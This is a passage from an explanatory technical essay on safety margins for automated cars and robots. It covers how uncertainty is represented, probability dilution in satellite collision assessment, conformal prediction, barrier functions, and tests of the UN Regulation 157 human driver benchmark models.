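Low prediction errors don't guarantee a good model, however. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a predicted path can be very close to the real one and still run into a car in the next lane. In addition, recordings show only how people responded to what the other cars actually did. A controller that considers squeezing into a small gap needs a prediction of how the driver behind would respond, and if few drivers in the recordings tried this, the model has little data to base that prediction on.

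### Who is harmed when the assumption is wrong

Different wrong assumptions affect different people. Worst-case planning mostly delays passengers and other road users, but it can also be dangerous if a car brakes for something that never happens or stops halfway through a merge.

When a safety model assumes a limit on foreseeable behaviour, the harm falls on people near someone who exceeds it. Suppose one braking event in 100,000 is harder than the assumed maximum. A fleet that followed other cars through ten million braking events a day would meet about a hundred of these. Many would end without a crash, because the automated cars would often have more than the minimum gap. In the others, the automated car's passengers would be hurt even if the car were blameless under RSS.

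Relying on a proper share is also difficult because people in different places may share the work differently. A car trained in a city where turning drivers give way may drive into the side of one who doesn't in another city. Cosner and colleagues propose comparing shares between regions in future work. Shares may also change over time within a city. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake for them, they may step out more often, and a model trained on their earlier behaviour would then overestimate their caution.

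A designer can combine the assumptions to limit these risks. Suppose the robot in the corridor moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs half a metre to stop. It can head for the space it predicts the two people will make, and stop if they haven't moved in time. The assumption that they will cooperate determines the route, while a more cautious assumption about how fast they might approach determines when the robot must start braking.

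This works well for slow robots, which can usually stop without endangering anyone. It is harder on a motorway, where a car halfway into the next lane may have no safe way to abandon the manoeuvre. Before it moves over, the car has to decide how far to trust the driver behind.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one braking event in 100,000 exceeds 8 m/s², they would need about 300,000 independent events with none above that limit. They would need separate figures for motorways and city streets, and for each region where driving customs differ. A few hours of recordings from one campus provide far too little data.

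A larger version of the test by Cosner and colleagues could show whether learned shares are safer than even ones. If the true violation rates were 0.83% and 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 scenes per filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would first have to check whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones, including when another car pushes in.

Researchers could find out how much people accommodate robots by repeating the cafeteria trial with the planner chosen at random for each run and the operator out of sight. Running it again in the same place after several months would show whether people had begun to take advantage of the robot's caution.

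Even with better data, designers and regulators would still have to decide how much delay to accept for each crash avoided. If a longer gap prevented one injury a year in a city but added a minute to every commute, two regulators with the same figures could reasonably choose different bounds.

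## Disagreement over how to represent uncertainty

A gap of 10 m meets a 1% chance constraint in the car-following scene because the calculation assumes that emergency stops make up exactly 1% of braking events. If the true share is 3%, the rear car will crash three times as often as predicted. CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, would also be wrong, because it uses the same probabilities. Designers have to estimate these probabilities from limited data, and engineers disagree about how a machine should represent uncertainty.

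### Four margins for one camera

Suppose a robot has to keep away from people, and its camera sometimes overestimates how far away they are. In 99 tests, the error averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 10 cm. The designer wants to add a margin that covers the error in at least 95% of cases.

| Representation | What the designer assumes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded set | The error never exceeds 50 cm | 50 cm |
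| One distribution | The error follows a normal distribution | 16.4 cm |
| Set of distributions | The mean and standard deviation are right, but the distribution may have any shape | 43.6 cm |
| Coverage guarantee from data | The next case resembles the 99 recorded ones | 21 cm, if that was the 95th smallest error |

A designer can represent uncertainty as a bounded set, which specifies what errors are possible but not how often they occur. Worst-case barrier functions use this representation. If the bound is correct, the safety margin covers every possible error, but the robot keeps extra distance to allow for errors that may never occur.

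A single distribution gives the smallest margin here and lets the designer calculate averages and CVaRs. But the margin depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where the designer has the least data. Only about five of the 99 test errors lie beyond the 95% point.

Using a set of distributions protects against assuming the wrong shape for the error. The margin must be at least 43.6 cm, because an error of 43.6 cm in 5% of cases and −2.3 cm in the rest has the required mean and standard deviation. The set also includes a distribution whose error reaches 16.4 cm in 27% of cases, so a designer who wrongly assumed a normal distribution could see failures five times as often as intended. Protecting against this requires 27 cm more distance than the normal distribution would.

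The coverage guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which uses the recorded errors directly and doesn't assume a maximum error or a particular error distribution. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the recorded ones, and it puts no limit on how large the error can be in the remaining 5% of cases.

### Probability dilution

Satellite operators have argued for years about what they can learn from a single probability distribution. When tracking data suggest that two objects in orbit will pass close to each other, an event called a conjunction, the operator of a working satellite must decide whether to move it. The data give an estimated miss distance and its uncertainty, which the operator uses to calculate the probability that the true distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, describing practice at NASA in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment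 Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, write that operators typically move the satellite if this probability reaches 1 in 10,000.

A version in one dimension shows the difficulty. Let x be the estimated miss distance, R the collision radius and σ the standard deviation of the error. The calculated probability of a collision is

Φ((R − x)/σ) − Φ((−R − x)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With x = 50 m and R = 10 m, good tracking with σ = 10 m gives 0.003%. If σ is 50 m, the probability rises to 9.7%. If σ is 500 m, it falls back to 1.6%, because the other object could be almost anywhere in a wide strip and only a small part of the strip counts as a collision. Very poor data thus make the encounter look safer than middling data do. Specialists call this probability dilution.

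Dilution can hide real collisions. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-dimensional encounter between two objects heading for a direct hit. The collision radius was 10 m, and the error in each direction had a standard deviation of 100 m. In 2% of 10,000 simulated predictions, the calculated probability fell below the manoeuvre threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the operator would have stayed on course. Someone who took that threshold to mean that operators miss one collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200.

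In the same calculation, if the errors have a standard deviation of 500 m, the operator would miss about half of all direct hits. Above roughly 700 m, the operator would miss every one, because the calculated probability stays below 1 in 10,000 even if the estimated miss distance is zero.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, trace dilution to a general property of probabilities that represent belief. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior distribution over an unknown quantity and updates it with data to obtain a posterior distribution. The theorem concerns the posterior. Take any true value θ and any two numbers α and p between 0 and 1. Under mild conditions there is a set A that does not contain θ, and yet

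P[posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α] ≥ p,

where the outer probability refers to repeated draws of the data. With α = 1% and p = 99%, for example, some false statement receives at least 99% belief in at least 99% of data sets.

The proof takes a tiny neighbourhood of the true value and lets A be everything outside it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* compares this to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. There is nothing paradoxical about having been nearly certain, before the shot, that the bullet would land outside that circle.

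The comparison is fair for the theorem, which establishes only that such a set exists. It is less fair for the satellite case, because the operator cares about one small circle before seeing any data. That circle is centred on the satellite, and the hardware determines its size.

False confidence therefore matters when the neglected region has practical importance. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that it becomes extreme when the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one example, they estimate the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, from 100 noisy measurements of each. The standard error of each estimated mean is ten times the smaller mean, so the measurements contain almost no information about the ratio. Yet in more than 80% of simulated data sets, the posterior gives at most 5% probability to the range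 from 6 to 14, which contains the true ratio of 10.

A miss distance is also a non-linear function of two coordinates, and errors in the coordinates tend to lengthen it. In the direct hit that Carpenter and colleagues simulated, the true distance is zero, but the root-mean-square estimate is 141 m. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) show in *Space Oddity?* that this biases the calculated collision probability downwards. They don't consider dilution a paradox, because the satellites either will or won't collide, and the calculated probability is only an estimate that changes with the quality of the data.

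The probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to 100%, so the calculation turns a lack of evidence for a collision into a high probability of safety. One alternative is to test whether the data can rule out a collision, using a P-value. For each true position that would mean a collision, there is some probability of getting an estimate at least as far away as the observed one. The P-value is the largest of these probabilities.

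| Standard deviation | Collision probability | P-value for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.003% | 0.006% |
| 50 m | 9.7% | 42% |
| 500 m | 1.6% | 94% |

The P-value rises as the data get worse. A value of 94% means that an estimate of 50 m would be unsurprising if the objects were about to collide, not that a collision is likely. If the error model is right, an operator who stays on course only when the P-value is below 1% will miss at most 1% of collisions, whatever the quality of the tracking. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) reports a theoretical result that the collision probability is systematically lower than the P-value, as it is in the table.

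*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) proposes a related remedy. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but its intervals must contain the true value at their stated rate. In the paper's example, the collision radius is 2, the true distance is 1.99, the observed distance is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. The Bayesian probability of a collision is just under 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%.

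### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that a low probability is correct when operators know very little, because collisions are rare. Hejduk and colleagues give the example of two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. If that is all anyone knows, the cars are probably not next to each other, because two particular cars rarely are. Better information might still show that these two are adjacent.

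The usual calculation assumes a flat prior, which treats every position in an infinite plane as equally likely. Elkantassi and Davison point out that this amounts to believing that the other object will pass infinitely far away. The statistician Andrew Gelman, himself a Bayesian, argues in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that such priors lead to conclusions that are too strong, and that adding real prior information often weakens those conclusions.

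Better priors do not remove dilution. Operators consider only objects that enter a screening volume around the satellite, and Carpenter and colleagues put the prior chance of a collision with such an object at around one in a million. If tracking failed completely, a realistic posterior would return to about that figure, far below the threshold for moving the satellite. They also tried limiting the flat prior to the screening volume and concluded that this would usually make little difference.

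The two sides are answering different questions. A Bayesian probability with a good prior describes how often similar encounters end in a collision, while the P-value limits the share of collisions that go undetected. Suppose operators face a million encounters, all tracked so poorly that the calculated probability of collision never reaches 1 in 10,000. About one encounter will end in a collision, so the low probabilities are right on average, but the operator of that satellite will have had no warning. Neither measure replaces the other, and the choice between them depends on what operators give up by acting.

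Hejduk and colleagues used 2017 and 2018 data on about 11,000 conjunctions involving twelve NASA spacecraft to measure how many more manoeuvres a rule based on a bounded set would require. Two days before closest approach, 48 events required a manoeuvre under the usual threshold. A rule that kept the collision circle outside a 95% uncertainty ellipse would have required manoeuvres for 364. Manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and can create new dangers, such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues therefore recommend treating diluted probabilities like any others and moving a satellite only when there is positive evidence of danger.

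They add that about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. This is their weaker argument, because an unavoidable risk doesn't make an avoidable one acceptable. Their case depends on the number of needless manoeuvres.

Better statistics may reduce the number of false alarms. Carpenter and colleagues turned each of 19,317 recorded encounters into two test cases, one a hit and the other a miss. They report that decisions based on P-values produced fewer false alarms than decisions based on collision probability, for the same share of missed collisions. Half the cases were hits, so the test can't show where operators should set the threshold when hits are one in a million.

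### Distributional robustness

A designer who distrusts a single distribution can plan for the worst one in a set, an approach called distributional robustness. If Z is the cost and 𝒬 the set, the designer limits

max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z],

where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q.

Hejduk and colleagues describe a simple version for satellites. The operator tries every standard deviation up to the reported one and uses the highest collision probability. In the example with an estimated miss of 50 m and a standard deviation of 500 m, the probability peaks at 9.7%, when the standard deviation is about 50 m, so the operator would act on that instead of 1.6%. In the NASA data, this raised the number of manoeuvres from 48 to 95. But the method keeps the estimated miss fixed at 50 m while it shrinks the uncertainty. Better tracking would also change the estimate, so the method leaves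 out the most important case, in which the estimated miss could fall to zero.

Distributional robustness is mathematically equivalent to using a coherent risk measure, one that satisfies the first four of the six axioms for a robot's deposit. The two-car scene illustrates this for CVaR. With a gap of 10 m, an emergency stop causes an impact at 9.4 m/s and other stops cause none. If the designer fears that the true probability of an emergency stop could be up to five times the estimated 1%, the worst-case average impact speed is 0.05 · 9.4 = 0.47 m/s. CVaR at ε = 20%, calculated with the original 1%, is also 0.01 · 9.4/0.2 = 0.47 m/s.

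CVaR at level ε is the highest average cost that results when each outcome's probability can be multiplied by up to 1/ε, with the total staying at 100%. Every other coherent measure is also the highest average cost over some set of distributions, and every such set gives a coherent measure. These measures are subadditive because the worst distribution for two costs combined can't give either cost a higher average than that cost's own worst distribution does.

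Aversion to bad luck and doubt about the probabilities therefore have the same effect on the machine. This is convenient for calculation but can confuse designers. Suppose one team chooses CVaR at 20% to be cautious, and another, unaware of this, raises the assumed frequency of emergency stops to 5% because it distrusts the data. The car then applies both adjustments, and the calculated risk is 2.35 m/s instead of 0.47 m/s.

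This approach protects only against the distributions in the set. CVaR reweights outcomes that are already in the model, so it can't cover a front car that hits a stationary lorry if the model gives this a probability of zero. Other sets allow the outcomes themselves to change. A common one limits the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in outcomes that turns one distribution into another, and someone has to choose the limit. With a limit of 0.02 m/s², braking in every emergency stop could increase from 8 to 10 m/s², because these stops are 1% of events and a change of 2 m/s² in each averages to 0.02 m/s² across all events. The 35 m gap would then be too short.

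### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids choosing a distribution or a set of them. The designer first trains a prediction program on some of the data and keeps other data aside for calibration. Suppose these contain 99 cases. For each one, the designer runs the program, measures how far its prediction was from the truth, and then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 95%, the margin is the error in position

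(99 + 1) · 0.95 = 95,

so the designer takes the 95th smallest. The reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. When a new case arrives there are 100 errors in all, and if the cases are alike, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 95%.

"Alike" here means that the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states the guarantee under this condition and combines it with barrier functions for teams of robots.

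*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a ballbot, a robot that balances on a single ball. The planner's simplest way to predict where obstacles will go is to assume that each one keeps its present velocity. Obstacles turn and change speed, so these predictions become less accurate further into the future. The planner therefore enlarges each obstacle by a separate conformal radius at each future step and plans a path around the enlarged shapes.

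A guarantee for each step is weaker than a guarantee for the whole path. If a path has 20 steps and the radius fails in 5% of cases at each step, the failures could fall on different paths, so that every path contained one. The designer could guarantee 95% for the whole path by dividing the 5% equally among the steps, but this would require a failure rate of 0.25% per step and at least 399 calibration cases. The designer would need fewer cases by recording the largest error along each calibration path and using the 95th smallest of 99 such values as the radius.

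The 95% is also an average, both over the calibration data a designer might have collected and over the situations the robot meets. With 99 calibration cases, about one designer in twenty would get a margin that covers less than roughly 91% of new cases. If nine in ten people are adults, whose movements the program always predicts within the margin, and the rest are children, for whom it fails half the time, overall coverage is 95%, but coverage is only 50% for children. Calibrating separately for children would help, if the robot can tell who is a child.

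The robot's own behaviour can also break the guarantee. Suppose a designer calibrates the margin on recordings of people walking past a slow robot that keeps its distance. The people mostly walk straight, so the prediction errors are small and the margin is small too. With this margin, the new robot drives closer to people, who dodge it, and the predictions get worse. The new cases are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the designer recalibrates on new data, the margin grows, the robot keeps away, people walk straight again, and the new margin is too large. Repeated recalibration may settle on a stable margin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

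One response is adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the margin while the robot is running. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) belongs to this line of work. In the basic method, the robot keeps a working failure rate ε_t and updates it after every prediction:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + η · (ε − m_t),

where ε is the target rate, η a small step size, and m_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With ε = 5% and η = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which enlarges the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so over a long run about one prediction in twenty fails, even if people change their behaviour.

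This guarantee holds only over the long run. All the misses could happen within a single minute in crowded surroundings, and nineteen good predictions don't make up for one miss that leads to a collision.

### Barrier functions with an uncertain state

The same choice of representation arises inside a safety filter, because the barrier condition depends on the true state and the robot has only an estimate of it. In the earlier example, the robot's speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance from a boundary in metres. If its sensor reads 2 m and may be wrong by 20 cm, the true distance could be as little as 1.8 m, so the speed limit has to be 1.8 m/s. Engineers generalise this by enforcing the condition for every state consistent with the estimate.

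Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, tighten the condition without using a bound on the error:

∇h · f(x,u) + α(h(x)) ≥ ρ(y),

where y measures how strongly the control affects h. One suitable choice is ρ(y) = γ₁y + γ₂y², with two positive constants. For the robot, y is 1, and setting both constants to 0.1 limits its speed to the measured distance minus 0.2. If the sensor overestimates the distance by up to 10 cm, their theorem guarantees that the robot stays on the right side of the boundary. If it overestimates by 30 cm, the robot approaches until the sensor reads 20 cm, and by then it is 10 cm over the line. Their formula gives the same 10 cm.

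The designer therefore needs an error bound to work out what the controller guarantees, but not to build it. Larger errors lead to larger violations instead of a sudden loss of any guarantee. This is useful if the designer has drawn the boundary half a metre in front of the real hazard, but less so in traffic, where the extra space may not exist. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts robust barrier functions while the robot is moving.

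Tightening fails when the robot's possible positions require it to steer in opposite directions. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, considers a system that drifts away from the centre of its safe set, like a robot on a rounded ridge. Its position x must stay between −1 and 1 and changes at the rate x + u, where u is the command, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. If the estimated position is zero and the error is at most 0.5, any command between −0.25 and 0.25 satisfies the condition for every possible position. If the error may be as large as 0.6, the robot might be at 0.6, where the condition requires a push to the left, or at −0.6, where it requires a push to the right. No command satisfies the condition at both positions, even though the robot may be safely in the middle.

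The main simulation shows that a controller can bring about this situation by itself. The system behaves like a weight on a spring with friction, and the forbidden states surround the point where it would come to rest. The controller's estimates of position and velocity were each accurate only to within 0.5. It used the smallest command that satisfied the barrier condition for all possible states, whenever one existed. From several starting points, it steered the system into a region where no such command existed.

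The remedy adds further barriers that keep the system in states where the right direction to push is always known. In the simulated example, a second barrier was enough. The added barriers shrink the original safe set, but a safe command always exists within what remains. The theory assumes that commands can be as strong as necessary, which no real motor allows, and that the true state always lies within the stated bound.

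*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) obtains that bound from conformal prediction, for systems with known equations of motion and bounded measurement noise. A bound based on data is easier to justify than a guess, but for a barrier function it has to hold continuously. If a bound held for 95% of separate estimates and the robot updated its estimate ten times a second, the bound would fail on average five times every ten seconds. So the designer has to calibrate it on whole runs, as with the ballbot's path.

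Sensor readings create another difficulty when the robot represents its belief as a probability distribution. A new reading can reveal an object nearby, so the belief jumps although the robot has hardly moved. Han and colleagues, who tested their controller under water, prove that the robot stays safe between readings, when it can protect itself by choosing good commands. The robot can't choose what the next reading will be, but they derive an explicit condition under which a reading preserves safety.

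### When each representation has the advantage

A bounded set suits uncertainty that has a physical limit. For example, tyre grip limits how hard the car in front can brake, and engineers can measure that grip. No similar limit supports a bound on how suddenly a pedestrian may turn, and a wide bound may leave the robot with no permitted command.

A single probability distribution is a good choice when an operator makes many similar decisions and knows how often the bad event occurs. The operator should then be able to check the probabilities by counting how many of the cases given a 1% probability went wrong. This is nearly impossible for satellites, where Carpenter and colleagues count only one collision, in 2009, as a missed detection. Operators must rely on simulated collisions instead, so the results depend on how realistic the simulated errors are.

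Conformal prediction suits frequent, moderate errors in conditions that stay the same, but it is unsuitable for proving that a failure is extremely rare. Guaranteeing at most one failure in ten million cases would require about ten million calibration cases. Engineers can calculate such a low rate from a single probability distribution, but only by assuming the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

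Sets of distributions make most sense when the designer can say what might be wrong with the estimate. For example, a recording with one emergency stop in a hundred braking events is consistent with a range of emergency-stop frequencies up to about 5%. A Wasserstein limit of 0.02 m/s² chosen without such reasoning is another guess.

The choice of how to represent uncertainty depends as much on the consequences of caution as on the data. A delivery robot that stops for a doubtful reading loses only a few seconds, so its designer can have it stop whenever the data fail to rule out a collision. Unnecessary caution is a bigger problem for a satellite, which has limited fuel for manoeuvres, and for a car on a motorway, where braking hard endangers the people behind.

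Experiments could test at least the claims about coverage. Researchers could randomly assign one of the four margins to the same robot for each trip and record how often the error exceeded the margin for adults, for children and in crowds. They would need to repeat the count after people had become used to the robot.

A designer can also represent uncertainty differently for different quantities. In the two-car scene, the designer can use tyre grip to bound the front car's braking, use recorded errors to set the distance sensor's margin, and give the frequency of emergency stops as a range.

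## Disagreement over whether the formulas match human standards

An engineer can prove that a 35 m gap prevents a crash between the two cars if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². But showing that keeping this gap is what people mean by driving carefully requires evidence about people, which a mathematical proof can't provide. A formula can therefore be mathematically correct and still misrepresent what people mean by careful driving.

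The formulas are hard to compare with human standards because people don't have a single standard. Many drivers follow other cars more closely than they would advise a learner to, and a juror may blame a defendant for something the juror often does. An engineer who wants to match human standards therefore has to choose between how people drive and how they judge driving, and then decide which people to observe or ask.

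The "competent and careful" driver is the best test case. UN Regulation No. 185 leaves manufacturers to interpret the phrase, but the older Regulation No. 157 contains two sets of equations describing such a driver, and researchers have compared both sets with real drivers.

### The two simulated drivers of UN Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and may ask a person to take over. The original text, reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, requires these systems to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, unless the regulation gives a more specific rule.

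An annex published by UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, applies this standard to three dangers: another car cuts in, the car in front leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car in front brakes suddenly. A computer simulates a human driver in many versions of each situation. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the situation counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid the collision too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable, although UNECE expects automated systems to manage some of these situations. A worse simulated driver makes the test easier to pass, because fewer situations count as preventable.

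The annex offers two simulated drivers, and both can only brake. The first responds to a cut-in as follows.

| Step | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The other car's centre moves away from the centre of its lane | more than 0.375 m |
| Evaluating | The driver judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| Reacting | The driver gets ready to brake | 0.75 s |
| Checking | The driver brakes only if the cars are about to collide at their present speeds | within 2 s |
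| Braking | Deceleration builds up over 0.6 s | to 7.6 m/s² |

For sudden braking, the simulated driver's reaction time starts when the car in front slows at more than 5 m/s². In the two-car scene, the front car makes an emergency stop, so it starts at once. The simulated driver covers 23 m before braking, 11.5 m while the deceleration builds up and 20.7 m after that, a total of 55.2 m. The front car needs 25 m to stop, so the crash is preventable if the gap was at least 30.2 m. A crash at a gap of 25 m is therefore unpreventable under the model, which takes the gap as given, even though a careful driver might never have followed that closely. Read literally, the model also implies that the simulated driver would hit a car that slowed at a steady 4 m/s², because the reaction time would never start.

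The second simulated driver, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, replaces yes-or-no thresholds with degrees of danger between 0 and 1. For a cut-in, it first checks whether the other car could drift into its path before it has finished passing:

s/w < (g + L₁ + L₂)/(v_r − v_f) + 0.1.

Here s is the sideways distance between the cars, and w is the sideways speed of the other car. g is the gap along the road, L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the cars, and v_r and v_f are the speeds of the simulated driver and the other car.

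If the check finds a risk, the model calculates two degrees of danger. The first, P, allows for the other car suddenly braking at 7 m/s². It is zero if the simulated driver could then stop comfortably, at 4 m/s², and it reaches 1 when even the driver's hardest braking, 6 m/s², would leave no more than a small margin. The second, C, assumes that the other car holds its speed, and rises above zero only when a collision is close. After 0.75 s the driver brakes at

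4P m/s² if C = 0, and 4 + 2C m/s² if C is positive.

The model skips the sideways check when it is following another car. At 20 m/s, it starts to slow down when the gap falls below 40.4 m, which happens to equal the RSS safe distance in the two-car scene. When the gap is 35 m, it brakes at about 1.2 m/s², even if the car in front is doing nothing unusual.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier test of these models on dangerous events. They used recordings from SHRP2, an American study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. A search for dangerous cut-ins returned 685 events. Reviewers examined 209 of them and discarded most, for reasons such as poor video, a distracted driver or a driver who steered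 instead of braking. This left 38 events, all near-crashes.

The researchers reconstructed the other car's path by drawing boxes around it in the video. They then removed the human driver's response, so that the driver's car continued at constant speed, and let each simulated driver take over in turn. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| Result | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
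|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later than the human | 27 events | 10 events |
| Didn't brake | 4 events | none |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane (humans: 63%) | 35% | 71% |

The first model's main weakness is its fixed delay. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide leaves the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide. By the time the simulated driver can first brake, the car is 10 cm over the line if it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, and 1.25 m over if it moves at 1.5 m/s. Human drivers tend to respond faster when a situation is more urgent, at least when the car ahead is braking. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways fast.

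The Fuzzy Safety Model has nearly the opposite fault, because it can brake earlier than a human would. Suppose it drives at 20 m/s and is about to pass a car doing 15 m/s in the next lane, 15 m ahead and 1.7 m to the side. Both cars are 5 m long, so the pass will take 5 s. If the other car drifts over at 0.35 m/s, it would close the side gap in 4.9 s, just before the pass ends, so the model brakes at 4 m/s². Most drivers would wait to see whether the drift continued. In five of the events the model braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

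Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model seems neither competent nor careful and the second may be overly careful. They recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed. They also mention a Waymo model in which the simulated driver responds when events differ from what it expects.

The crash count is weaker evidence than it looks because the sample included only events in which the human avoided a crash, so no model could do better than the humans on that measure. Even if one in ten competent drivers would have crashed in such situations, the sample would contain only the other nine. The crash rate is also imprecise, since three crashes in 24 dangerous events are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 32%.

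The timing comparison has a smaller problem, because the researchers counted the human response as starting when deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce by easing off the accelerator. This may explain part of the first model's half-second lag. But the link between the crashes and fast sideways movement suggests a real defect in the model.

A better test would select cut-ins by how dangerous they were at the start, whatever happened next, and would include crashes. That needs far more data, because only three of the 685 events were crashes. At that rate, researchers would have to search about 23,000 events to find 100 crashes.

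### How careful should the benchmark be?

The Fuzzy Safety Model came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) objected that the models then in the regulation either did nothing or braked fully, whereas defensive drivers slow down gently in advance to avoid emergencies. When the researchers added this anticipation, their model classified many fewer situations as unpreventable. They also compared four models, including RSS, with real traffic data and found theirs the most suitable.

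Mattas and colleagues published their paper before the test on near-crashes, but it partly answers the criticism that the model is too cautious. They wanted the model to raise the safety standard for the first automated cars, and a benchmark that brakes early does this. However, their traffic data came from everyday motorway driving, which shows little about how people respond in an emergency.

Whether early braking is a fault depends on what the model is for. In a car's controller, it would annoy passengers and endanger the traffic behind. When the model serves as a benchmark, early braking only moves some crashes from the unpreventable to the preventable category. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and swerves across a second or two later. The Fuzzy Safety Model has already slowed down for the drift, so it avoids a crash that a good human driver might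 not avoid. Because the benchmark counts that crash as preventable, the manufacturer has to do better than a competent and careful human.

A regulator may have good reasons to demand that, since an automated car can monitor every lane at once without lapses. But it would be a demanding standard for machines, and it would be inaccurate to call it the performance of a human driver.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, take "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean skill in critical situations. They want data from skilled drivers, and report that the first model's parameters came from trained drivers making emergency stops. This makes that model's late responses more surprising. One possible explanation is that the experiments measured how fast people brake once they know they must, whereas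 the difficulty in a cut-in is recognising when they must brake.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object to measuring only collisions. A car that parks across two spaces, for example, has not parked competently even though it hit nothing. They propose scoring cars on ten characteristics, including patience, anticipation and communication, with thresholds taken from "optimal driving data". This leaves the hardest step undone, because someone must decide which recorded drivers were optimal before the data can be used to set thresholds.

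The regulation is not consistent about its benchmark either. Under one definition in the UNECE text, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A few pages later, the text requires manufacturers to show that the system adds no risk compared with manually driven vehicles, without specifying competent and careful driving. Like the EU's definition, the second comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is more lenient.

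The proposed guidance for the newer UN rules does not endorse any one model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers who rely on data from a population of drivers would have to select, process and interpret the data appropriately. Not endorsing a single model prevents a flawed one from becoming compulsory, but it leaves the choice to the company that has to pass the test.

Researchers could at least test whether a simulated driver looks careful to people. They could show driving examiners animations of the same cut-ins, with responses from the models and from real drivers in random order, and ask which drivers they would pass. If examiners failed the driver that brakes early about as often as the one that brakes late, the Joint Research Centre's model would need changing even though it never crashed.

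### Two crashes and two verdicts

The second human standard concerns blame. Cosner and colleagues applied their learned shares of responsibility to two collisions. They plotted each car's share of the duty to avoid the other and how far it fell short of that share at each moment.

In one collision, a car was crossing a junction when another hit it from behind. For more than two seconds before the crash, the rear car had the larger share of responsibility for avoiding a collision. It fell well short of that share several times, while the front car mostly met its own. Cosner and colleagues hold the rear car responsible, and few people would disagree.

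The other collision is harder to judge. A car was driving along a road when another turned into its lane. At first the turning car had the larger share of responsibility, because it should not have pulled in front of the other. As it joined the lane and sped up, the shares became similar. Both cars fell short of their responsibilities, but the car already on the road kept accelerating and fell much further short just before impact. Cosner and colleagues conclude that merging was irresponsible but that the car that kept accelerating was "ultimately culpable".

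They acknowledge that this reading is subjective and one of many possible interpretations. For example, suppose the merging car had fallen short by 4 m/s for one second, and the other car by 2 m/s for three seconds. The merging car would have the larger single shortfall, but the other would have the larger total, 6 m against 4 m. The formula doesn't determine whether blame should be measured by the largest shortfall or the total.

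The method also tends to give late actions more weight. Its barrier function projects only one second ahead and assumes both cars hold their speeds. If the cars are closing at 10 m/s, the shared constraint is almost satisfied at a gap of 30 m but violated by about 5 m/s at 20 m. A reckless merge may therefore produce only a small violation when it happens, and the large violations come later, when the other driver is responding to it.

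The old doctrine of last clear chance is a legal precedent for such a weighting. Under it, American courts could place the whole loss on the party with the final opportunity to avoid an accident, even if the other had been careless first. Most states have since replaced it with rules that compare the fault of both sides. Applying RSS would mean checking whether the turning car left enough room during the merge. An analysis of causal responsibility might find both drivers' actions decisive.

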